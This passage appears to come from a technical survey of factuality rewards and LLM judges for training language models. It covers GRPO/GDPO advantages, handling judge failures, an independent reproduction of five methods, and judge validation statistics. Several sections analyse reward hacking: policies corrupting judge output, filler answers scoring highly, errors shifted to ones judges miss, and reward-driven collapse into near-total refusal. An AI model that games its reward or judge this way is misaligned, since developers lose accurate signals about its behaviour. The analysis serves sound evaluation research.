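Training now reinforces the answer that says Paris almost as strongly as the corrected one. The gap between their advantages shrinks from 2.35 to 0.12, so the policy learns about formatting but very little about Curie from this group. Dr. GRPO doesn't prevent this. It skips the division by the group's standard deviation, but the Paris answer's advantage still rises from −0.06 to +0.41. In a larger group of similar answers, the Paris answer's reward exceeds the mean once about 3% of the outputs are malformed.

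A reward that is too lenient towards malformed output causes the opposite problem. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes outputs that failed an automatic check but still got partial credit from a judge. With a judge score of 0.4 and a weight of 0.5, a broken output earned a reward of 0.2, so its advantage was positive whenever the group's mean reward was below 0.2. The paper suggests setting the judge's score to 0 if the check fails.

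A better solution is to compare answers on format and correctness separately. *GDPO* (2026) points out that adding rewards before normalizing them loses information. If a group has two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on format and on correctness, GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it wins on one measure or both. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results.

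In the Curie group, the format reward alone would give each well-formed answer an advantage of +0.58 and the malformed one −1.73. If the malformed answer gets no factual score, so that the factual comparison covers only the three well-formed answers, the combined advantages are −0.80 for Paris, +0.97 for the shortened answer and +1.56 for the corrected one, before GDPO's final rescaling across the batch. Training then discourages the error again. If the program instead gives the malformed answer a factual score of 0, the Paris answer's advantage goes back up to +1.00.

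### What format rewards achieve

Models usually learn formatting early. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with separate rewards for format, correct verdicts, useful discussion and efficiency. The format reward stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the others kept changing. The researchers therefore gave more weight during training to rewards that were still below target.

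| Training method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.45 | 83.98 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.74 | 84.98 |
| GRPO, adjusted weights | 89.98 | 85.64 |
| GDPO, adjusted weights | 91.33 | 87.54 |
| GDPO, adjusted weights, no format reward | 89.01 | 85.58 |

Separate normalization helped with either weighting. Removing the format reward lowered accuracy by about two points on each benchmark, even though Qian and colleagues measured it only on verdicts that a program could read. This may be because the other rewards depend on finding each part of the judge's output.

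The effect on the format itself can be much larger. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes in JSON. Removing the reward for validity cut the share of outputs with valid JSON from 92.1% to 68.3%. Removing the reward for required fields left validity at 90.5% but cut structural accuracy from 89.7% to 45.6%. Content quality scores stayed between 83 and 85 throughout. The study was small, with 250 training steps, but it suggests that a format reward should check each requirement separately.

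Better formatting does little for a model's other abilities. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a model trained only to produce well-formed output scored 15.1 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 13.0 before training. With a reward for predicting what would happen next, it scored 32.6. An ordinary format reward is still useful at the start of training, but an early rise in total reward may reflect only better formatting.

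### When the judge breaks the format

A judge can also return output that a program can't read, through no fault in the policy's answer. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) had a judge score answers in JSON and gave an answer 0 if the judge's output was invalid. They describe this as conservative. It would be conservative in an evaluation, where a failed verdict can't raise a model's score, but in training, a low score for one answer raises the advantage of all the others.

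Suppose the judge's output for the corrected Curie answer is unreadable. The developer could ask again, fill in a number, or leave something out:

| What the program does | Says Paris | Last sentence removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries and succeeds | −1.37 | +0.39 | +0.98 |
| Scores it 0 | +0.61 | +0.80 | −1.41 |
| Scores it 0.5 | +0.46 | +0.93 | −1.39 |
| Uses the mean of the other two | −1.22 | +1.22 | 0 |
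| Drops the answer | −1.00 | +1.00 | no update |
| Drops the group | no update | no update | no update |

A score of 0 makes training reinforce the wrong city and discourage the only complete and accurate answer. A default of 0.5 does almost as much harm, because the other answers score at least 0.80. Using the mean avoids penalizing the corrected answer, but it narrows the spread of the rewards, which inflates the other two advantages compared with dropping the answer. In a larger group, a single failure barely moves the mean but still penalizes the affected answer. With scores like these, the Paris answer rises above the mean once about 7% of the judge's outputs fail and count as 0.

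When a program can't read a judge's output, the best first step is to retry. Rehman and Yeh retry claim extraction up to three times. An identical retry may fail again if the judge's sampling has little randomness, as in Bhattarai and colleagues' set-up, so the second attempt should change something. If the judge reached its output limit, the retry needs a higher one. Raj and colleagues' judge scored 88.3 on JudgeBench but 83.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, because some outputs ended before the verdict.

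Failures of this kind are probably more common for long answers, which contain more claims, so the judge has more to write and is more likely to be cut off. Scoring those failures 0 would be a hidden penalty on length. In Bhattarai and colleagues' run, judgments with a reward of 0 became rarer during training. The answers may have improved, or the policy may have learned to write answers that the judge could process, and the published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

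Failure rates also depend on the judge, the prompt and the language. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that one large Qwen model returned readable JSON almost every time in most settings but often failed in Greek when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some judges also returned valid but empty JSON. For a claim-level reward, an empty list is more dangerous than an unreadable one. An empty list would score 0 under S/(T + 1), but would receive the full reward under a rule that gives 1 unless the judge finds a contradiction. The program should treat an empty list as a failure unless the answer makes no claims.

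If retries fail, developers can drop the affected answer or its whole group. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated environment, drops attempts interrupted by a server fault and calculates the mean and standard deviation from the rest. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) excludes the whole group if any reward is unknown. Dropping the group is simpler and avoids comparing an incomplete set, but it throws away usable judgments. With 16 answers per group and a 2% failure rate per answer, 28% of groups would contain at least one failure. Dropping single answers is therefore more practical for large groups.

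When a judgment can't be read, developers can drop the answer or score it 0, but neither option is safe if the policy can cause the failure. *Explore More, Drift Less* notes this risk for agents that run code and can crash their own environment, and reports no exact way to tell such a crash from a server fault. A policy could learn to write answers that make the judge's output unreadable, perhaps by including text that looks like the end of a JSON object. Dropping those answers would protect them from a low score. Scoring them 0 would discourage them, but it would also punish honest answers that hit a random fault. Developers can look for this problem by tracking the failure rate by prompt and by answer length throughout training, and by reading the answers whose judgments keep failing.

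## Whether the reported gains hold up in independent tests

The teams that designed the rewards also measured most of the training gains described so far, each with its own choice of model, questions, judge and metric. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent comparison of five such methods. They rebuilt each method as its paper describes, used each to train the same model, and ran the same tests on the results. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results, and no method substantially improved the model's scores on the shared tests.

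### The five methods

One of the five is the Meta method, which rewards factual precision and relevance. The other four are FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first trained a small Llama 2 model to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over its own. Although the retrieved versions were more accurate, the model's FActScore fell from 39.1 to 23.5, probably because it had learned to make claims its stored knowledge didn't support. For questions that ask for facts, FLAME therefore trains a model on its own answers, then uses DPO to make it prefer its most precise answers to its least precise ones. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for standard training, with no loss of helpfulness.

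*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, then trains on the labels with KTO, a method that doesn't need pairs of answers. The F1@100 of its 2-billion-parameter model rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The number of claims per answer doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1. On these averages, the extra claims account for about 95% of the gain in F1@100.

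*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO on short questions. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1, with further points for format and for supported claims in the reasoning. The paper tests one 7-billion-parameter model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. After training, the model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, but its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of correct answers stayed at five.

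*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks the model each training question six times to estimate whether the model knows the answer and how consistently it responds. *FAITH* adds this estimate to the prompt in words and trains the model with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. A second model, the rectifier, then corrects the answers using retrieved passages.

### Rebuilding each method as published

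The table compares the published gains with those that Amatya and colleagues measured in each method's own set-up, in points.

| Measurement | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography FActScore, compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign: F1@100, released 8-billion-parameter model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign: F1@100, retrained 2-billion-parameter model | +24.8 | −2.6 |
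| Meta method: biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH: precision on known questions, without the rectifier | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME still made biographies more accurate, but its answers were less helpful than the standard model's. The AlpacaEval judge preferred them only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the published results. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, and the original judge was no longer available, so the independent test used substitutes, which may explain part of the gap.

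The two FactAlign models gave opposite results. The retrained model did worse than its starting point, but the retraining left out the general-purpose preference data that the method also uses. Huang and Chen had reported a similar failure without those data, because the model began to repeat itself. The released model showed the clearest factual improvement in the reproduction. It made about as many claims as its base model but 19% fewer unsupported ones, and its precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%.

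After training, the accuracy of KnowRL's released model on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. However, it refused 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

Four of the reproduction's training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the time. The reward helps explain this. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 1, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below two-thirds. The four runs either skipped the initial supervised training or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the paper's. A run that followed the paper on both points refused only 0.2% of the time, so the outcome also depends on these training details.

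Amatya and colleagues trained the Meta method for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and predicted before the evaluation that the gain would be far below the published one. Their result shows that such a short training run isn't enough, but it can't show that the full method fails.

Most of FAITH's published gain seems to come from the rectifier stage. Precision rose by about 10 points with the full system, but by only 1.2 without the rectifier. The rebuild could not include this stage because its training data were missing.

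### The same model and the same tests

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They tested the resulting models on 817 TruthfulQA questions, 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 495 biography prompts and the 253 fact-seeking instructions in Alpaca-Fact. They used VeriScore to check the long answers. In the columns marked "relevant only", a claim counts as supported only if it also addresses the prompt.

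| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Relevant only | Alpaca-Fact precision | Relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Meta method | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
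| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH has the highest biography precision, but its answers are about three words long. The only other significant gain over the untrained model was in the Meta method's F1@K on biographies. With irrelevant claims removed, this score was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. The gain was not significant with K set to 23 instead of 20.

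The SimpleQA results show why accuracy should be read alongside refusal rates. The model trained with the Meta method answered 5.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 3.4% for the untrained model. But it declined 41% of the questions, down from 81%, so its wrong answers rose from 15% to 53%. FLAME declined more often, which raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but its overall accuracy hardly changed.

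These results come from small experiments. Amatya and colleagues ran the training only once for each method, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also trained adapters, small sets of added weights, instead of updating the whole model. The methods could still have an effect even though these experiments found no significant gains.

The shared test was also unfair to FLAME because it didn't really run the method as designed. FLAME's main idea is to avoid training a model on text from other sources, but the supervised stage used answers that Llama-2-70B had written for the earlier reproduction, not answers from the model being trained.

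### What the rewards credited instead

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favored filler, format or brevity over accurate and relevant answers. The problem differs from method to method.

**The Meta method** rewards filler. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the trained model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, so an off-topic answer can lose no more than that.

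This shows that the reward can be hacked, but not that the model learned to hack it. In the first run, which left out the relevance term, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. Among the methods that wrote full answers, the share of biographies containing filler ranged from 36% to 46%, with the Meta method at the low end. About 11% of the Meta method's supported claims in biographies were irrelevant, compared with 12% for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the shares were 25% for the Meta method and 20% for the untrained model.

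KnowRL's reward gives little useful guidance on long answers. The model doesn't produce the tags that the format check looks for, and the factual check finds Wikipedia pages by their titles, which ordinary questions don't supply. That leaves only the overall verdict on the answer. After training, the model's biographies were longer and less precise.

Training with FAITH makes answers extremely short. Biographies fell from 274 words to 3 after the supervised stage and stayed at that length after PPO. The supervised examples are short answers from question-answering datasets, and the reward model accepts an answer that is only part of the correct one. Amatya and colleagues count the short answers against FAITH because Dong and colleagues present it as a general method. But Dong and colleagues define their task as answering questions briefly, so the result doesn't contradict their own tests.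 It is still a good reason not to use FAITH for long answers.

FAITH's reward formula also gives the model no reason to refuse. The reward is a value between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's estimated knowledge of the question, plus 1 if the answer is correct. That value is the same for every answer to the question, so a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer. The rebuilt model almost never refused, although its estimator had marked 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset.

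FLAME and FactAlign show less obvious problems. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every reward, adjusting for length. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactAlign's reward gave FactAlign's answers only a slight advantage. The Meta reward gave the Meta model's answers a large advantage because all the others failed its format check.

The rewards can't explain all the damage, since much of it came before reinforcement learning. After supervised training alone, the Meta version scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA and FAITH scored 16.5%. Reinforcement learning then changed each method's accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision on long answers by less than three points. Developers should therefore test a model after each stage, or they may blame the reward for a problem with the supervised training examples.

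### How much the measurements vary

The same study found that choices in the evaluation often changed the scores more than the training did:

- **Claim extraction:** two runs of VeriScore returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the same answers.
- **Relevance:** removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, leaving FAITH aside.
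- **Recall budget:** the untrained model's F1@K on biographies was 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29.
- **Empty lists:** FAITH's Alpaca-Fact precision was 10% when answers without claims scored zero and 78% when the calculation left them out.
- **Short-answer judge:** replacing GPT-4o with an open model changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels.

The source of evidence had the largest effect on biographies. When VeriScore's checker used the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote full answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 35% to 14%. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, so many of the other claims may be true but missing from the article. FLAME and the Meta method also moved from just below the untrained model to above it, and the Meta method's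 lead was significant.

To check VeriScore's labels, two of the researchers independently reviewed 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both labeled. Where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same label 84% of the time. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

VeriScore therefore probably makes answers look less accurate than they are. If these rates held for every claim, the untrained model's biographies would have a precision of about 57%, not 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample had roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the rates leave out claims the reviewers disagreed on. In training, such mistakes would penalize a model for statements that the evidence supports.

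The relevance labels were also flawed, because the model that assigned them was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Since it removed some relevant claims, the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits on the effect of filler.

### Replies from the original teams

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between their papers and their released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication. It supplied the missing data for the rectifier and confirmed that one configuration file was lost. None of the teams appears to have published a response by early December 2026.

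### A second test of two rewards

*Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026, is another test of the Meta reward and the binary reward. The researchers trained five models with each reward as baselines for their own method. The separate figures for precision and recall (R_K) explain the F1@K results described earlier.

| Model | Precision: untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Recall: untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
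|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% | 63.2% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 80.7% |

The Llama models gained by making more supported claims, while their precision stayed flat or fell. The Meta team, by contrast, had reported that Llama-3.1-8B's precision rose by more than 20 points. For the binary reward, the original study reported that the share of correct claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies rose from about 29% to 63%, but in *Only Say What You Know*, precision on biographies went from 30.7% to 29.6%.

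These reruns also differ from the original experiments. They used ordinary GRPO for both rewards, while the Meta team used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by answer length. This may be one reason the Llama models gained detail but not precision. The paper gives no training length for the two baselines and no weight for the drift penalty, which strongly affected the binary reward in the original experiments.

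The researchers also had an interest in showing that their own method was better. It labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, has GPT-5 rewrite the answer using only the reliable steps, and trains the model on the result. This training raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8% but lowered its recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. Like the gains that Amatya and colleagues set out to check, this result comes from the method's own designers.

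## How judge prompts are designed and validated

Two reviewers checked a sample of VeriScore's labels in 2026 and found that about a third of the rejections in the sample were wrong. By then, researchers had been using VeriScore for two years to score and train models. A developer can catch such faults earlier by building a judge in a fixed order: defining the labels, writing the prompt, collecting human labels, using some of them to revise the prompt, and testing it on the rest.

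### Defining the label

The definition has to settle cases that reasonable people would label differently. Suppose an answer claims that Marie Curie was born in Poland, and the biography gives her birthplace as Warsaw, then part of the Russian Empire. One annotator might accept the claim because Warsaw is in Poland today. Another might reject it because Poland was not an independent country in 1867. If the definition doesn't cover historical borders, no prompt can match both annotators.

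The definition can also determine which judge looks best, as the 60 relabelled rows in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* showed. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found the same effect with *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for tools that detect made-up references in scientific papers. It has 14 kinds of error, four of which involve a real paper cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. Leaving out those four changed the rank of 12 of the 20 tool set-ups. Counting a flag on a real paper as a false alarm changed the rank of 16 and put a different set-up first.

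### Writing the prompt

To write MedScore's extraction prompt, Huang and colleagues categorized the bad claims that FActScore's prompt produced from medical answers, then wrote instructions to prevent each kind. They also had GPT-4o split eight varied sentences into claims using FActScore's prompt, corrected the poor claims by hand, and added the results to the new prompt as examples.

The same method works for a labelling prompt. The most useful examples are pairs of borderline cases with different labels. The earlier Paris and France case gives one such pair, because the evidence supports the claim in only one direction. An obvious case, such as a claim that repeats the evidence word for word, helps the judge little.

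Developers also need to test a prompt on text unlike the text they used to develop it. Huang and colleagues ran MedScore and VeriScore on answers that ordinary people had written on Yahoo. MedScore extracted no claims from 10% of these answers, compared with 0% of the original medical answers. For VeriScore, the share rose from 15% to 54%. Some of the Yahoo answers probably contain nothing to check, so a developer would have to read the answers that yielded no claims to tell how many are failures.

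### Collecting human labels

At least two people should label the same claims, using the written definition and without seeing the judge's verdicts. Where they disagree, the definition may be unclear. If it is, fixing it and relabeling the affected claims is better than taking a majority vote, which would leave the same unclear definition in the judge's prompt.

The developer then splits the labels into a development set for revising the prompt and a test set for the final check. All labels for a question should go in the same set, because claims about the same question share evidence. If one answer about Curie's death is in the development set and another is in the test set, a prompt that happens to mention Passy will look better than it is. The test set also loses its value if the developer keeps changing the prompt in response to test results.

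### Testing each step

A correct total doesn't show that the steps behind it work. Suppose the extractor changes "Paris" to "Passy" in the original Curie answer, and the judge then wrongly rejects the claim about radium. The score is 8/9, exactly what it should be, although both steps failed. Averages over many answers can hide the same problem, with false acceptances making up for false rejections. Each step therefore needs its own test:

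| Step | Input | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Whole answers | Whether the claims are entailed, complete and understandable alone |
| Evidence | Correct claims with a known source | How often the search finds a passage that settles the claim |
| Label | Correct claims with the right passages | How often the judge gives the human label |
| Total | Whole answers | The difference from a score based on human claims and labels |

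If the judge's scores will be used as a reward, the last test should also check whether the judge ranks several answers to the same question the way people do, because GRPO compares answers within a group.

One of Kim and colleagues' experiments shows why evidence and labels need separate tests. A rule-based program caught 98.5% of references with swapped author lists, while GPT-5.1 alone caught 44.8%. GPT-5.1 still caught only 47.8% when its prompt included the program's findings. A developer who saw only the 47.8% figure might try to improve the search, when the problem was that the model didn't act on what the search had found.

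### Why 90% agreement can be worthless

Agreement is the share of claims on which the judge's label matches the human's. It is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people label 90 of 100 claims as supported and 10 as unsupported. Judge A accepts all 100, while Judge B accepts 82 of the supported claims and rejects 8 of the unsupported ones. Both judges have 90% agreement, even though Judge A detects none of the unsupported claims.

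| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 91% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Judge A accepts every claim, so its specificity is 0. If its verdicts were used to compute a factual-precision reward, the reward would be 1 for every answer with at least one claim, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

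Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the human would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. Judge B accepts 84% of all claims, so its chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.772, and its kappa is (0.90 − 0.772)/(1 − 0.772) ≈ 0.56.

Kappa reveals judge A's weakness, but it also depends on the share of claims that are unsupported. If half of the claims were unsupported, judge B would have a kappa of 0.71 with the same sensitivity and specificity. Those two measures are easier to compare across test sets, and they show which kind of error a judge makes.

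Ten unsupported claims are too few to measure a judge's specificity well. If the judge labels 8 of the 10 correctly, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. A developer should collect extra unsupported claims for the test, preferably real errors from model answers.

### Correcting a biased score

If a judge's error rates are known, a developer can correct its average score. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80. It reports that 76% of a model's claims are supported. The true share is

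(0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80

This works because the accepted claims are a mixture. If 80% of the claims are supported, the judge accepts 0.80 × 0.90 of all claims correctly and 0.20 × 0.20 wrongly, which adds up to 0.76. In general,

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often.

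Without the correction, a judge makes models look more alike than they are. With the error rates above, a model whose true share is 60% gets a reported score of 62%, and one whose true share is 90% gets 83%, so a 30-point gap is reported as 21 points.

The correction is meant for reporting scores, not for computing rewards. It subtracts a constant from every score and divides by another constant, so it doesn't change the order of the answers in a rollout group. If the reward is factual precision alone, it doesn't change the GRPO advantages either.

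### How certain the corrected score is

The corrected score has two sources of error, because the developer has measured a limited number of claims with the judge and estimated its error rates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues combine both in a confidence interval. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the squared standard error is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / J²

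Here p is the reported share, θ the corrected share, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The judge labelled n claims, and people labelled m₁ claims as supported and m₀ as unsupported.

Suppose n is 1,000 and there are 100 human labels of each kind. The corrected score is then 80%, plus or minus 8 points. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 76%, plus or minus 2.6 points, which is narrower but excludes the true value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, while corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

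More human labels help most where they reduce the largest source of uncertainty. In this example, Lee and colleagues' rule divides 200 labels into about 138 supported claims and 62 unsupported ones, which narrows the margin to 7.4 points. That division suits estimating the average score, but a developer who mainly wants to know how many false claims the judge accepts would still need to label more unsupported claims.

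The formula also treats claims as independent, but claims from one answer often succeed or fail together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) computes intervals by repeatedly resampling the data in units that match the evaluation's design. For claim-level judging, the natural unit is the whole answer.

Using a judge isn't always better than using human labels alone. If the 200 human labels came from a random sample of the model's own claims, they would give the true share within 5.5 points without a judge. When Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, none was accurate enough for the corrected score to improve on human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the corrected score to do so, even in the most favorable case. A judge saves labor mainly when one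 set of human labels can be used for many models, which requires the judge's error rates to stay the same across those models.

### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unstable when J is small. For a judge that accepts 60% of supported claims and 50% of unsupported ones, J is 0.10, so a one-percentage-point error in the reported share moves the corrected share by ten percentage points.

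Correcting a judge's scores with one shared set of error rates can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but the judge's raw scores put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points, and the shared correction widened Qwen's lead to 33 points. The 95% interval was 19 to 49 points, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant. This happened because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (J = 0.38).

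The most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, PPI++, uses human labels for each model's own answers. It starts from the average human label and adjusts it by how much the judge's average on the unlabelled answers differs from its average on the labelled ones. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead of 14.9 points was too large. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

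Training a policy against the judge is a more serious case, because training can change the errors that reach the judge. Suppose 80% of the policy's claims are supported both before and after training, but the policy has replaced obvious errors with ones the judge tends to miss, so the judge now accepts 60% of unsupported claims instead of 20%. The share of claims the judge accepts rises from 76% to 84%. Correcting these figures with the old error rates gives a rise from 80% to 91%, even though the true rate has not changed. The correction allows for a change in the share of false claims, but it assumes they remain equally hard to recognize. The developer therefore needs new human labels for claims from the current policy.

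### Comparing the judge with human annotators

People disagree with each other, so no judge can match all of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. The test has five steps:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and measures how well that person and the judge each agree with the others on every example.
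3. The researcher counts how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of the judge.
5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and adjusts for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

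Suppose two annotators label "Marie Curie died in Paris" as contradicted and a third chooses "not enough information". If the third is set aside and compared with a judge that says "contradicted", the judge does better on this example because it agrees with both remaining annotators, while the third agrees with neither.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of the datasets. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, but asking for step-by-step reasoning did not bring a similar benefit.

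When nearly all claims are supported, the basic test can pass a judge that accepts everything. Suppose 90% of claims are supported and each annotator makes independent mistakes on 5% of claims. The judge does worse than an annotator on most of the unsupported claims but ties or does better on all the others. With a margin of 10 points and a few hundred examples, it would probably pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a developer should use it or check specificity separately.

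*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every example. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and compares agreement before and after. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The measure of agreement corrects for chance, so the judge that accepts everything in the example above would clearly fail, lowering agreement from about 0.61 to 0.26.

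With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed the test in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each judge raised this to 47%. The test often needed only about 100 items. Passing shows only that the judge can replace a typical annotator. If the annotators share a misconception about Curie, a judge with the same misconception will do well.

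### Stress tests

A test set of ordinary answers contains few of the odd cases that a policy might produce in training. A developer can create them by changing the answer, the evidence or the prompt in ways that have a predictable effect:

| Change | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|
| Reword the prompt without changing the definition | Keeps the same labels |
| Repeat the same call five times | Gives the same labels each time |
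| Replace "Passy" with "Lyon" in the biography | Accepts "died in Lyon" and rejects "died in Passy" |
| Add five filler claims to the answer | Still rejects "Paris" and marks the filler as irrelevant |
| Change the year of birth from 1867 to 1876 | Rejects that claim and no others |
| Submit nothing, or only praise for Curie | Returns no supported claims |
| Add "Experts have verified every statement above" | Keeps the same labels |

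Rewording a judge prompt can change the judge's error rates substantially. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 four versions of a prompt for checking 150 references. With the default version, it wrongly flagged 58% of the valid references and caught 91% of the false ones. With a shorter version, it wrongly flagged only 21% of the valid references but caught only 72% of the false ones. The ranking of the four models they tested hardly changed between versions, so a single prompt may rank models reliably even when the error rates it produces are unreliable.

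**Repeated calls** to a judge show how much its verdicts vary by chance. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* repeats each judgment five times and compares every pair of results. It also runs the judge with strict, neutral and lenient instructions and counts the verdicts that stay the same. A judge that accepts everything would get a perfect score on both tests, so stability matters only if the judge is also accurate.

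Planted errors are useful because the right label is known, but they can be too easy to spot. Kim and colleagues built a simple classifier that used only surface features of a reference, such as its length and which fields it contained. Without checking whether any paper existed, it caught 47% of the false references in one part of the benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. A similar test on planted factual errors would show whether a judge could be detecting signs of editing instead of the mistake. The validation set should also include real errors and answers with a fact removed.

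Empty and formulaic answers test both the judge and the scoring program. An answer that says only "Marie Curie's life remains an inspiration" has no checkable claims, so a reward that only penalizes contradictions gives it the maximum score. The judge has made no mistake here, so if that score is unacceptable, the reward needs a separate check for content.

### Optimizing the prompt automatically

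A prompt optimizer automates the revision step. It typically runs the judge on labelled examples, has a language model describe the mistakes, writes new versions of the prompt and keeps those that score better. The gains for judges have been modest. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), judges optimized with 250 labelled examples gained 3.8% in precision on average, often by accepting fewer wrong answers.

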